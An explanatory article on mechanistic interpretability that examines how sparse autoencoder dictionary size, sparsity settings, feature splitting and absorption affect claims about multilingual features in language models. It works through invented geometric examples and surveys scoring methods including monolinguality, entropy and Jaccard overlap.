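# Feature splitting, absorption and dictionary size in claims about multilingual features

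## What a dictionary feature is, and what it means to call one multilingual

Large language models such as Claude, Gemma and Llama can read and write many languages. A model might represent a concept like "plural" or "bridge" once for all its languages, or separately for each. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, often investigate this question with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that rebuilds the model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, called the *dictionary*. Each unit in the dictionary is a *latent*, although many papers call it a "feature".

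Some latents respond to the same concept in many languages. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported many of these in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and made the question of multilingual features prominent. For instance, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired strongly on the opening of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages.

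The people who train a dictionary choose its size, how sparse it must be and what text it learns from. With different choices, the same model can yield one latent for a concept or a handful of per-language ones. Finding one latent for the bridge in many languages therefore doesn't establish that the model has a single concept of the bridge that all its languages share, though that may well be true.

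### The vectors inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the list has 512 entries. Larger models use several thousand. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update and adds it on:

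$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that layer's attention update. Attention (Attn) brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, which is therefore a running total of the layers' outputs so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field). Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and its value at one token and one layer is a residual-stream activation. At the word "houses", that one vector may have to encode that the text is English and that the word is a noun, is plural and concerns buildings.

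Looking for "plural" in a single neuron, meaning one entry of such a vector or one unit inside an MLP, usually fails. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron that Anthropic researchers found in a small model in 2023. It responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Nothing in the residual stream's computation singles out individual entries, so a concept can lie along any direction, meaning any fixed combination of entries. This is part of the reason a single entry picks up a little of many concepts. The other proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can do this. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular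 directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and the interference between them is tolerable as long as few are in use at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can mix meanings even where features do not outnumber neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, one can try to recover the directions. An SAE takes an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and computes $M$ latent activations from it, where $M$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder is

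$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Each latent has its own row in the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. The dot product of that row with $x$, plus a bias, gives the latent a raw score, and the function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. A latent whose activation stays above zero *fires*. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

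The decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $f_i(x)$ sets how much of it is added to the sum. Each latent also has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two vectors to be the same, but Templeton and colleagues let them differ.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

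The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the *sparsity penalty*, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Neither term refers to concepts or languages. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that the two terms conflict for a dictionary of fixed size, because fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction.

Researchers enforce sparsity in several ways. An L1 penalty makes $S$ the sum of the latent activations, which drives weak activations to zero but also shrinks strong ones. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which its activation is zero, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine this with a penalty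 on the number of active latents. Both TopK and JumpReLU are in current use. For example, *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual generation, uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama.

*Dictionary size*, or width, is $M$, the number of latents. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and L0 was below 300 in all three. Dictionary size can overstate the number of latents in use. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that did.

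Gao and colleagues, who trained a 16-million-latent dictionary on OpenAI's GPT-4, mention an extreme case that shows why these settings matter. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a latent for each possible vector, but it would contain no structure worth studying. It would also contain no multilingual latents, however much the model's languages had in common, because a French word and its English translation would almost never produce identical activations.

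A *transcoder* has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE. According to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, it differs only in its training objective, which is to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Cross-layer transcoders, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) places in the same family, predict the outputs of several layers. Researchers must also choose a size and a sparsity setting for these dictionaries.

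### A latent is not yet a model feature

Cunningham and colleagues assume that activations are sparse sums of unknown "network features", and they hope to learn a dictionary in which every network feature has a close match. *Model feature* is a convenient name for one of these unknown features, a direction or quantity that the language model uses. Gao and colleagues and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) call the learned units latents, which helps to distinguish them from model features.

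A dictionary's latents may not match the model's underlying directions, because the training loss doesn't measure that match. The loss rewards good reconstruction from few latents, which more than one dictionary can achieve. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) observes that a larger dictionary may build a vector from several narrower latents where a small one uses a single latent. Barez and colleagues report that two training runs of the same SAE on the same data, from different random starting points, often agree on fewer than half of the latents, though the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. They recommend treating the latents as one valid approximate decomposition. The ambiguity is worst when the underlying directions lie close together, as one would expect if a model has several directions for the same concept in different languages.

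A dictionary also leaves out part of the activation. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was not captured by any latent. Experiments on latents cannot detect anything in that remainder, a limit that *Language Defaults Before Content* states for its own analysis. A concept that seems to be missing in Serbian may therefore be in the part that the dictionary leaves out.

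### Three claims in one phrase

When someone says that a model has a multilingual feature for the plural, they may mean any of these:

- **Firing:** one latent fires on plural words in several languages.
- **Direction:** the model represents the plural along one direction, so that the step from a singular noun to its plural moves the activation the same way in each language.
- **Use:** the model's behaviour, such as its choice between a singular and a plural verb, depends on that one representation in every language.

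The firing claim is the easiest to check: run text through the model and the SAE, and see when the feature fires. The direction claim is about the model's own geometry and assumes that the concept has a direction at all, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Testing the use claim requires changing the activation and observing what the model does next. Brinkmann and colleagues offer more than one kind of evidence. They found a latent in Llama-3-8B that fires on plural nouns across languages, and they also report that activating a single plural latent can make a model predict plural verbs in different languages.

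How far can the claims come apart? Take *houses*, *maisons* and Serbian *kuće*, and pretend that each word is one token.

Suppose a model has separate plural directions for English, French and Serbian, each of length one. The directions are related but distinct, at 60 degrees to one another, and verb agreement in each language depends on a component that the other two directions lack. Suppose also that a dictionary trained on this model has only one latent available for the plural. If that latent matched the English direction, it would reconstruct the English plural perfectly but miss three quarters of the squared length of the French and Serbian ones, an average error of one half. A latent midway between all three would miss only one third in each language. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favours the midway latent, which fires on the plural word in all three languages with an activation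 of about 0.82. The firing claim is true of this latent, but the direction and use claims are false because the model has three representations and uses each for its own language.

Even steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the activation, would not expose the mistake. The blend contains some of each plural direction, so adding enough of it would favour plural verbs in all three languages. (How close the directions must be before they count as one is a matter of degree, and the direction claim has no sharp edge.)

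A model might have a single plural direction $p$ that verb agreement depends on in English, French and Serbian. Its activations might also include a direction for the language of the text, perpendicular to $p$ and to the other language directions, so that the activation on *houses* is $p + e_{\mathrm{en}}$. A dictionary of four latents could have one for the plural and one for each language. Two latents would then fire on *houses*, each with activation 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary of six latents could instead have one for singular nouns and one for plural nouns in each language. Only the English plural latent would then fire on *houses*, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the six-latent one has the lower loss because its L1 penalty is smaller. It contains no latent that fires on plurals across languages,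 even though the direction and use claims are both true of the model.

The direction claim can also be true when the use claim is false. *Kuće* means "houses", but the same form can mean "of the house", because Serbian endings mark case and number together. A model might represent the direction $p$ in all three languages but use it only for English and French verbs, and use a separate representation of the ending to produce Serbian verb forms. A latent for $p$ would still fire on *kuće*, but removing $p$ from the activation would disrupt verb agreement in English and French and not in Serbian.

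### False sharing and false separation

Inferring what a model represents from a dictionary's latents can therefore lead to two errors. *False sharing* means concluding that the model has one representation for several languages when it has a separate one for each, as with the blended latent. *False separation* means concluding that the model has a separate representation for each language when it has a single one for all of them, as with the six-latent dictionary.

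Training can produce dictionaries that misrepresent what a model shares across languages. In *feature hedging*, a dictionary that is too small blends correlated model features into one latent, which can create apparent sharing. In *feature splitting*, several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary, and they may divide along language lines. In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent already represents its meaning, so a latent for the plural may stop firing in one language but still fire in the others. Both splitting and absorption can hide real sharing. A single dictionary may show both false and hidden sharing, because its one size and one sparsity setting must suit concepts as common as the plural and as rare as a particular bridge.

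## How a feature is scored as shared or language-specific

A dictionary has thousands or millions of latents, too many to inspect by hand in every language. Researchers instead take the dictionary as given, run text in several languages through the model, record when each latent fires and compute a score from the record. Some scores describe a single latent, for instance how much more it fires in French than in other languages. Others compare two texts by the latents that fire on both.

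### Monolinguality: a difference in mean activation

In layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent had a high mean activation on Chinese text and a very low one on text in nine other languages. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this pattern into a score, which they call monolinguality. For latent $s$ and language $L$, out of $K$ languages, it is

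$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L, \qquad \mu_s^L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_L|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_L} f_s(x), \qquad \gamma_s^L = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_L$ is the set of residual-stream activations from text in $L$, $\mu$ is the latent's mean activation in that language, and $\gamma$ is the average of its mean activations in the other languages. Deng and colleagues computed the score on 100 sentences in ten languages from Flores-200, a collection of parallel translations. Because the sentences have the same content in every language, a large difference should come from the language rather than the topic.

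Deng and colleagues rank all latents by $\nu$ for each language and call the top ones language-specific, without using a cutoff. Any ranking has top latents, so the evidence that these are language-specific is the size of their scores. In most languages the first latent scored far above the others, and the top four all scored far above a randomly chosen latent.

A latent can score high for one language even if it is just as active in another. Suppose a latent has a mean activation of 10 in both Spanish and Portuguese and 0 in the other eight languages. Its score for Spanish is $10 - 10/9$, or about 8.9, which is higher than the score of a latent with a mean of 8 in Spanish and 0 everywhere else. A similar overlap occurred in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French latent was also among the top two for Spanish.

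The score also favours latents that fire often. A latent for the Spanish word for "bridge" might fire on one token in a thousand with an activation of 50, which gives a mean of 0.05. A latent that fires on 80% of Spanish tokens with an activation of 10 has a mean of 8. The top of the ranking will therefore consist of latents that mark text as Spanish, and latents for the Spanish variants of particular concepts will rank far lower.

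Deng and colleagues found support for this reading of the top latents by taking sentences that ended in a noun and replacing the noun with its equivalent in another language. The Spanish latents activated more strongly on a French or Korean noun after Spanish text than on the same noun alone, so they respond to the surrounding language as well as to the word itself.

### What removing the top latents does

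Deng and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They removed each one from the residual stream by *directional ablation*:

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length one. This deletes everything in the activation that lies along $\hat{d}$, whether or not the latent fired. They ablated the top two latents for each language and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token less well. The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in other languages, by an amount that varied a good deal between layers.

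In some layers, ablating the top two French latents together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. Deng and colleagues call the French latents synergistic. The joint effect on French may be larger because the two latents carry some of the same information, so the model can still use one when only the other is ablated. The dictionary might even have split a single French feature of the model into these two latents.

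The ablations are good evidence that predictions in a language depend on a few directions that matter much less for other languages. They don't show whether the model's concepts are shared. If a model had one plural direction for all its languages and a separate direction for "this text is French", ablating the second direction would also make the model worse only at French.

### Entropy: how evenly a latent fires

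Another kind of score ignores the strength of activation and counts only how often a latent fires. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted one from earlier work on neurons. They call their method SAE-LAPE, where LAPE stands for "language activation probability entropy". Let $p_j^k$ be the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which latent $j$ fires. Dividing each rate by the sum over all $K$ languages gives shares $q_j^k$ that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of those shares:

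$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{m} p_j^m}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_j^k \ln q_j^k$$

The entropy is 0 if the latent fires in only one language and $\ln K$ if it fires equally often in all $K$. Dividing by $\ln K$ normalises it to between 0 and 1. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) uses a normalised version over five languages, but counts the 16-token sequences in which a latent fires, not the individual tokens.

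Take a latent that fires on 20% of tokens in each of five languages. Every share is 0.2, the entropy is $\ln 5$, and the normalised score is 1, the highest possible. Now suppose that a larger dictionary trained on the same model has five latents in its place, one per language, each firing on the same tokens as before in its own language and never in the others. Each has a single share of 1 and an entropy of 0. If the activation is 5 whenever a latent fires, the monolinguality score changes just as completely:

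| | One latent for all five languages | Each of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 20% in every language | 20% in one language, 0% in the rest |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0 |
| Monolinguality in its own language | 0 | 1 |

Counting latents would give one fully shared latent for the first dictionary and five fully language-specific ones for the second, even though the model's activations and the computation that follows from them are the same in both cases.

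Entropy is much less sensitive to a gap in a single language. If the original latent fires on 20% of tokens in four of the languages but only 5% in the fifth, its normalised entropy is still 0.95. The latent could miss three quarters of the relevant cases in Serbian, say, and still look almost perfectly multilingual. Detecting such a gap requires checking the firing rate in each language separately.

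The normalised score also depends on which languages the researchers include. A latent that fires equally often in French and Spanish and in no other language scores 0.43 in a study of five languages and 0.26 in a study of fifteen, so the same latent looks more language-specific in the larger study.

A feature's firing rate and activation strength can also point to different languages. Andrylie and colleagues describe a latent in layer 8 of their model that SAE-LAPE classes as Japanese-specific but that activates strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words. It may well fire most often in Japanese and most strongly in Bulgarian.

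### Which latents SAE-LAPE can find

Andrylie and colleagues studied mainly Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers. They used publicly available TopK dictionaries of MLP outputs, one per layer. Each dictionary has about 131,000 latents (about two million across all layers), of which at most 32 are active on a token. Their text covered 15 languages, with roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each.

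Andrylie and colleagues consider only latents that, in at least one language, fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. They assign each of these latents to every language in which its firing rate is at least 50% of its highest rate. They call a latent language-specific if it is assigned to one language, and language-shared if it is assigned to several.

Andrylie and colleagues added the filters because latents fire so rarely. The original method, designed for neurons, discarded any activation probability below the 95th percentile. That percentile was a high cutoff for the neurons of Llama 2 70B, at 0.505, but for the latents it was 0.0007 and would have excluded almost nothing. The researchers were also looking specifically for latents that fire often.

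SAE-LAPE found 540 language-specific latents and 503 shared by 2 to 15 languages, together about 0.05% of the two million latents. Few could have passed in any case, because at most 32 latents are active per token. The firing rates in a layer therefore add up to at most 32 in any language, so fewer than 320 latents per layer can fire on over 10% of that language's tokens.

The filters exclude nearly all per-language variants of a concept. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Russian would fire on only a tiny fraction of Russian tokens. Even a latent for something as common as plural nouns would probably fail the 98% requirement, because many sentences contain no plural. The latents that pass mostly mark a language by features such as its common endings, function words or sentence structure. The 540 latents are therefore not evidence that the model has separate concepts for separate languages.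 A dictionary could also have split thousands of concepts by language without increasing that number.

Some of Andrylie and colleagues' descriptions sound like concepts, such as a Thai latent for the word "Thailand" and a Portuguese one for "Brazil". But a latent that fires in 98% of Thai examples can't be responding only to the country's name. A language model generated the descriptions from each latent's strongest activations, and Andrylie and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions largely miss the weaker ones.

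Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the latents shared by all 15 languages and tracked perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text. At the strongest setting, perplexity rose in every language, by about 10% in English and French and about 26% in Turkish and Bulgarian. The latents therefore affect the model's predictions in all 15 languages, but this doesn't show that they stand for the same concept in each.

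The 50% rule is also a choice. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee et al., 2026) reused SAE-LAPE with a ratio of 80%. Consider a latent that fires on 30% of French tokens and 20% of Spanish ones. Under the 50% rule, Spanish needs a rate of at least 15%, so the latent is shared. Under the 80% rule, Spanish needs at least 24%, so the same latent is specific to French. For Gemma's JumpReLU dictionaries, the paper also counted only the 200 strongest latents on each token, because SAE-LAPE was designed for TopK dictionaries and the number of active latents varies in JumpReLU ones.

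### The "universal" latents of Tiny Aya

*Inside Tiny Aya* (Shaikh, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) classified a whole dictionary, not just its most frequent latents, and labelled about 76% of the latents "universal". Tiny Aya is a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models from Cohere Labs, built for more than 70 languages. The dictionary for the main version covers layer 28 of 36 and has 16,384 latents. The test text was about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 61 languages.

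The classification depends on where a latent's firing is concentrated:

- **Language-specific:** at least 60% of the firing is in one language. This gave 226 latents, about 1.4%.
- **Script-specific:** at least 50% is in one writing system. This gave 975, about 6%.
- **Universal:** the entropy of the firing across writing systems is at least 0.70. This gave 12,504, about 76%.

The remaining 16% or so were "mixed". Shaikh and colleagues did not test how the shares would change with other thresholds.

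Raw firing counts would have distorted the result because some languages activate far more latents than others. An average Irish token activated about 645 latents, compared with about 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Before any correction, Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 latents that met the language-specific rule. Shaikh and colleagues then gave every language the same total number of firings, which reduced the total from 941 to 226. Irish still had 93 of these, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none.

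A latent counts as "universal" if it fires across scripts, whatever it responds to. One of the universal latents does seem to represent a shared concept, since it fires on ordinal numbers in six scripts. But a latent that fired at the ends of sentences, or weakly on almost anything, would also qualify. Because the entropy is calculated over scripts rather than languages, a latent could also be universal without firing on several of the languages that use the Latin alphabet.

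The dictionary's settings probably raised the percentage of latents scored as universal. Shaikh and colleagues trained it with an average of 64 active latents per token, but about 140 were active in use. Some latents with low activations then fire broadly and are counted as universal, so the researchers are more confident that shared latents dominate than they are in the exact percentage. The dictionary also has only 16,384 latents, fewer than 270 for each of 61 languages, so it could hardly have given every language its own set of concepts even if the model did.

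SAE-LAPE's nearly equal numbers of language-specific and shared latents are consistent with this, because the 76% is a share of all the latents in one layer, while SAE-LAPE counts only the tiny fraction that pass its filters.

### Overlap between two texts

Instead of scoring latents one at a time, researchers can take a sentence and its translation and ask how many active latents they share. The usual measure is the *Jaccard overlap*. If $F(s)$ is the set of latents active on text $s$, the overlap between texts $s$ and $t$ is

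$$J(s,t) = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(t)|}{|F(s) \cup F(t)|}$$

It is 0 if the texts have no active latents in common and 1 if they have exactly the same ones.

Suppose an English sentence and its French translation each activate 20 latents, 12 of them common to both. The union has $20 + 20 - 12 = 28$ members, so the overlap is $12/28$, or 0.43. In a second dictionary for the same model, 4 of those 12 are each split into an English and a French version. Each sentence still activates 20 latents, but only 8 are now common, so the union grows to 32 and the overlap falls by more than 40%, to $8/32$, or 0.25.

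The measure also penalises any difference in the number of active latents. In Tiny Aya, the average English token activates 143 latents and the average Irish token activates 645. If an English text and its Irish translation activated those numbers of latents, their overlap could be at most 0.22, even if the Irish text activated every latent that the English text did.

To compute an overlap, researchers must choose which tokens to check and what counts as active. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a study of Serbian's two scripts, counts any latent with an activation above zero on the last token of the sentence. The dictionaries use JumpReLU, so any latent above zero has already cleared its own learned threshold. In the layer Karne checked, the median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only about 12% were within 10% of their thresholds. *One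 Language, Two Scripts* (2026) also uses the last token but with a fixed cutoff of 0.1. That cutoff would make no difference on Karne's dictionary, because the lowest learned threshold in the layer was about 201.

The choice of token matters more. Karne also tried combining all the tokens of a sentence. Taking each latent's maximum over the sentence pushed the overlap close to 1 for all pairs of sentences, related or not, and taking the mean gave erratic results from layer to layer. Only the last token cleanly separated translations and paraphrases from unrelated sentences. However, the result then describes only one position in each sentence, and a latent for a word near the beginning may no longer be active there.

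An overlap figure also needs a baseline, since some latents fire on almost any text. Karne found a mean overlap of 0.13 between English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. With about 22 active latents per text, that is roughly five shared latents per pair.

This kind of baseline doesn't correct for splitting. If unrelated sentences in the example above share 5 of their 20 latents, the baseline overlap is 0.14, and translations in the first dictionary score three times that. If the four latents that split were all about sentence content, the baseline is still 0.14 in the second dictionary, but translations score only 1.75 times the baseline.

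Karne repeated the comparisons with a dictionary 16 times as wide (about 262,000 latents). The overlaps were lower throughout, but their order and their pattern across layers hardly changed. Karne attributes the drop to sparser firing in the wider dictionary. Splitting by language might contribute, but it can't fully explain the drop, because overlap also fell between English sentences and their English paraphrases. Whatever the cause, absolute overlaps from dictionaries of different widths are not comparable.

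### Overlap between ranked lists

Researchers studying one concept often compare lists of top-ranked latents instead. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, scores each latent by how much more often it fires on slang than on literal uses. The top English latent in layer 20, for instance, fired on 59.9% of the slang examples and 7.8% of the literal ones. A latent counts as cross-linguistic if it is among the top 100 in all three languages studied. Brinkmann and colleagues similarly start from the top 32 latents for each grammatical concept and count the languages in which each latent is influential.

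The dictionary in *A Universal Vibe?* has more than 100,000 latents, so three random lists of 100 would almost never have one in common. The length of the lists is a more serious problem than chance overlap, because a latent ranked 90th in two languages and 101st in the third doesn't count as cross-linguistic, though it would with slightly longer lists.

Splitting can lower the count of shared latents in two ways. If a slang latent splits into one version per language, each version appears on only one language's list, so none counts as shared. If it splits within English, for example into separate latents for insults and greetings, the new latents take up several of the 100 places on the English list. They can then displace a shared latent that did not split, which will no longer count as shared.

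## Why larger dictionaries divide one concept among languages

Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an email attachment, as a string of letters and digits. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained several dictionaries on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model and found that larger dictionaries had more latents for base64 text. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this *feature splitting*. A concept that occurs in many languages could split in the same way, into one latent per language.

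### From one latent to several

Of the three base64 latents, one fired mainly on letter tokens and another on digit tokens. These two raised the probability of much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave far less weight to other digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The third latent fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, though this pattern was not apparent at first.

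*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the replacement of a broad latent by narrower ones that together cover roughly the same set of cases and hardly overlap with one another. Per-language latents would meet the second condition almost automatically, because a piece of text is usually in one language.

Larger dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet also had more specific latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. But some of the additional latents were for new concepts. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and no nearby latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

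The Golden Gate Bridge latent that fired in Chinese, Russian and Greek came from the 34-million-latent dictionary, so the concept had not split completely by language even at that size. But a much more ordinary item can split in a smaller dictionary. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trained one dictionary on several language models, reports two latents for "United" and warns that counting latents overstates the number of concepts.

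### What a split by language saves

Simple geometry shows why a concept might split by language even when the model has a direction that all the languages share. The calculation that follows is an invented illustration, not a published result. Let the activation for a concept in language $i$ be

$$x_i = s\,(c + e\,u_i)$$

Here $c$ is the direction common to all languages, $u_i$ is a direction found only in language $i$, $s$ is the strength of the concept on this token, and $e$ is the size of the language-specific part relative to the common part. All the directions have length one and are mutually perpendicular. Suppose there are five equally frequent languages, $e = 0.5$, and the decoder has no bias.

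If the dictionary has only one latent for the concept, its best direction is the average of the five activations. For $n$ languages, the share of the squared length that it fails to reconstruct is

$$\frac{e^2\,(1 - 1/n)}{1 + e^2} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{1.25} = 0.16$$

With five latents, the dictionary can have one pointing along each $x_i$. These per-language variants reconstruct every $x_i$ in full, and still only one fires on each token. The cosine similarity between any two of them is $1/(1+e^2) = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees.

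A dictionary could also reconstruct everything with one latent for $c$ and one for each $u_i$. This is the solution that matches the model, but two latents then fire on each token, with activations $s$ and $es$. These sum to $(1+e)s$, whereas a variant has a single activation of $\sqrt{1+e^2}\,s$.

| Latents for the concept | Active per token | Left unexplained | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all five languages | 1 | 16% | 1.02$s$ |
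| Five variants | 1 | 0% | 1.12$s$ |
| One common latent and five language latents | 2 | 0% | 1.50$s$ |

The variants are therefore the cheapest exact solution under an L1 penalty, although the model has a common direction by construction. (The earlier example with plural nouns was the same calculation with $e = 1$.)

Each variant can also fire only in its own language. If the encoder vector of the French variant lies along the French $u_i$, its score is zero in the other four languages, while its decoder vector still contains both $c$ and $u_i$. The encoder vectors of the five variants would then be perpendicular even though their decoder vectors are close together, so comparing only the encoder vectors would miss the common part, $c$.

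If the dictionary has two, three or four latents for the concept, some languages have to share a latent. If one latent fires at a time, each additional latent removes another 4 percentage points of error, however the languages are grouped. French could share a latent with Spanish or with Korean. Real languages are not all equally far apart, so Spanish and Portuguese would probably still share a latent at dictionary sizes where Spanish and Korean no longer do. Still, chance differences in training could determine the grouping when two options are about equally good.

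### Which solution a dictionary has room for

The width of the dictionary determines which of these solutions are possible. With 1,000 concepts in 20 languages, a separate latent for each concept in each language requires 20,000 latents. If the language directions are the same for every concept, 1,000 concept latents and 20 language latents are enough. A dictionary of about 1,020 latents can therefore combine any concept with any language, but it is too small to give each pair its own latent.

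Between those sizes, a dictionary could split some concepts and leave others whole. Replacing one shared latent with 20 variants uses 19 more latents and reduces the L1 penalty by about $0.38s$ each time the concept occurs. The total reduction is greatest for concepts that occur often, so those would probably split first. A rare concept like the Golden Gate Bridge might remain whole even in a very large dictionary, particularly as rare concepts tend to get their own latent only in large dictionaries.

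The figure of 1,020 holds only if the French part of "bridge" is the same as the French part of "cheese". If every concept had its own French part, the dictionary would need 1,000 common latents and 20,000 language-specific ones, which is more than it would need to give each variant its own latent. Keeping the concepts whole would then not save latents at any dictionary size.

The way a dictionary enforces sparsity also affects splitting. Suppose that ten concepts are active on one French token. The dictionary can represent them with ten shared latents and one latent for French, which makes eleven active latents, or with ten French-specific latents. TopK limits the number of active latents, so splitting all ten concepts frees one latent for other uses, but splitting only one frees none. Under an L1 penalty, each split lowers the penalty on its own. This suggests that L1 dictionaries should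 split by language more readily. But the penalty can't be the only factor, because Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries split features in general more often than L1 ones.

### The general latent can come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a general latent lost to splitting as dictionaries grow should return once the dictionary is large enough. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

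Their clearest example is the letter "a" at the start of a word. In the smallest dictionary, one latent fired on at least 88% of cases for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the most general latent fired on all the "ah" cases but on only 24% to 39% of cases for each of "ab", "ap" and "as", which had their own latents. The largest dictionary had a latent for each of the four prefixes and a general one that fired on at least 93% of cases for every prefix.

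Peng and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents available for a family of related features. With one latent, the dictionary learns a mixture of the whole family. With one latent per member, or five for the languages above, each latent blends the general feature with a specific one. With a sixth latent, the dictionary can represent the general feature and the five specific ones separately.

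The five variants already reconstruct everything in the illustration, but a sixth latent helps if the language-specific part varies in size. If $e$ is 0.25 half the time and 0.75 otherwise, the direction of $x_i$ changes from token to token, and a single French variant leaves about 4% of the squared length unexplained. A common latent and a French latent still fit exactly, because their activations can vary separately. Peng and colleagues assume this kind of variation in their theory.

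The experiment varied the limit on active latents as well as the width. The smallest dictionaries allowed 32 active latents per text and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller dictionaries too, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared at middle widths. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents. They also suspect that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's dictionaries was too strong, and that the neighbouring San Francisco latents are blends that share a component.

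If that is right, a concept could split by language in a dictionary with few active latents but not in one of the same width with more active latents. But the experiment was on prefixes in embedding models, and residual streams may behave differently.

Peng and colleagues also report that many latents survive as dictionaries grow. For about 70% of the decoder directions in their 4,096-latent dictionaries, every larger dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold is too loose to rule out a split by language. In the illustration, the single latent for all five languages has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with each variant, so it would count as surviving even after it had split into five.

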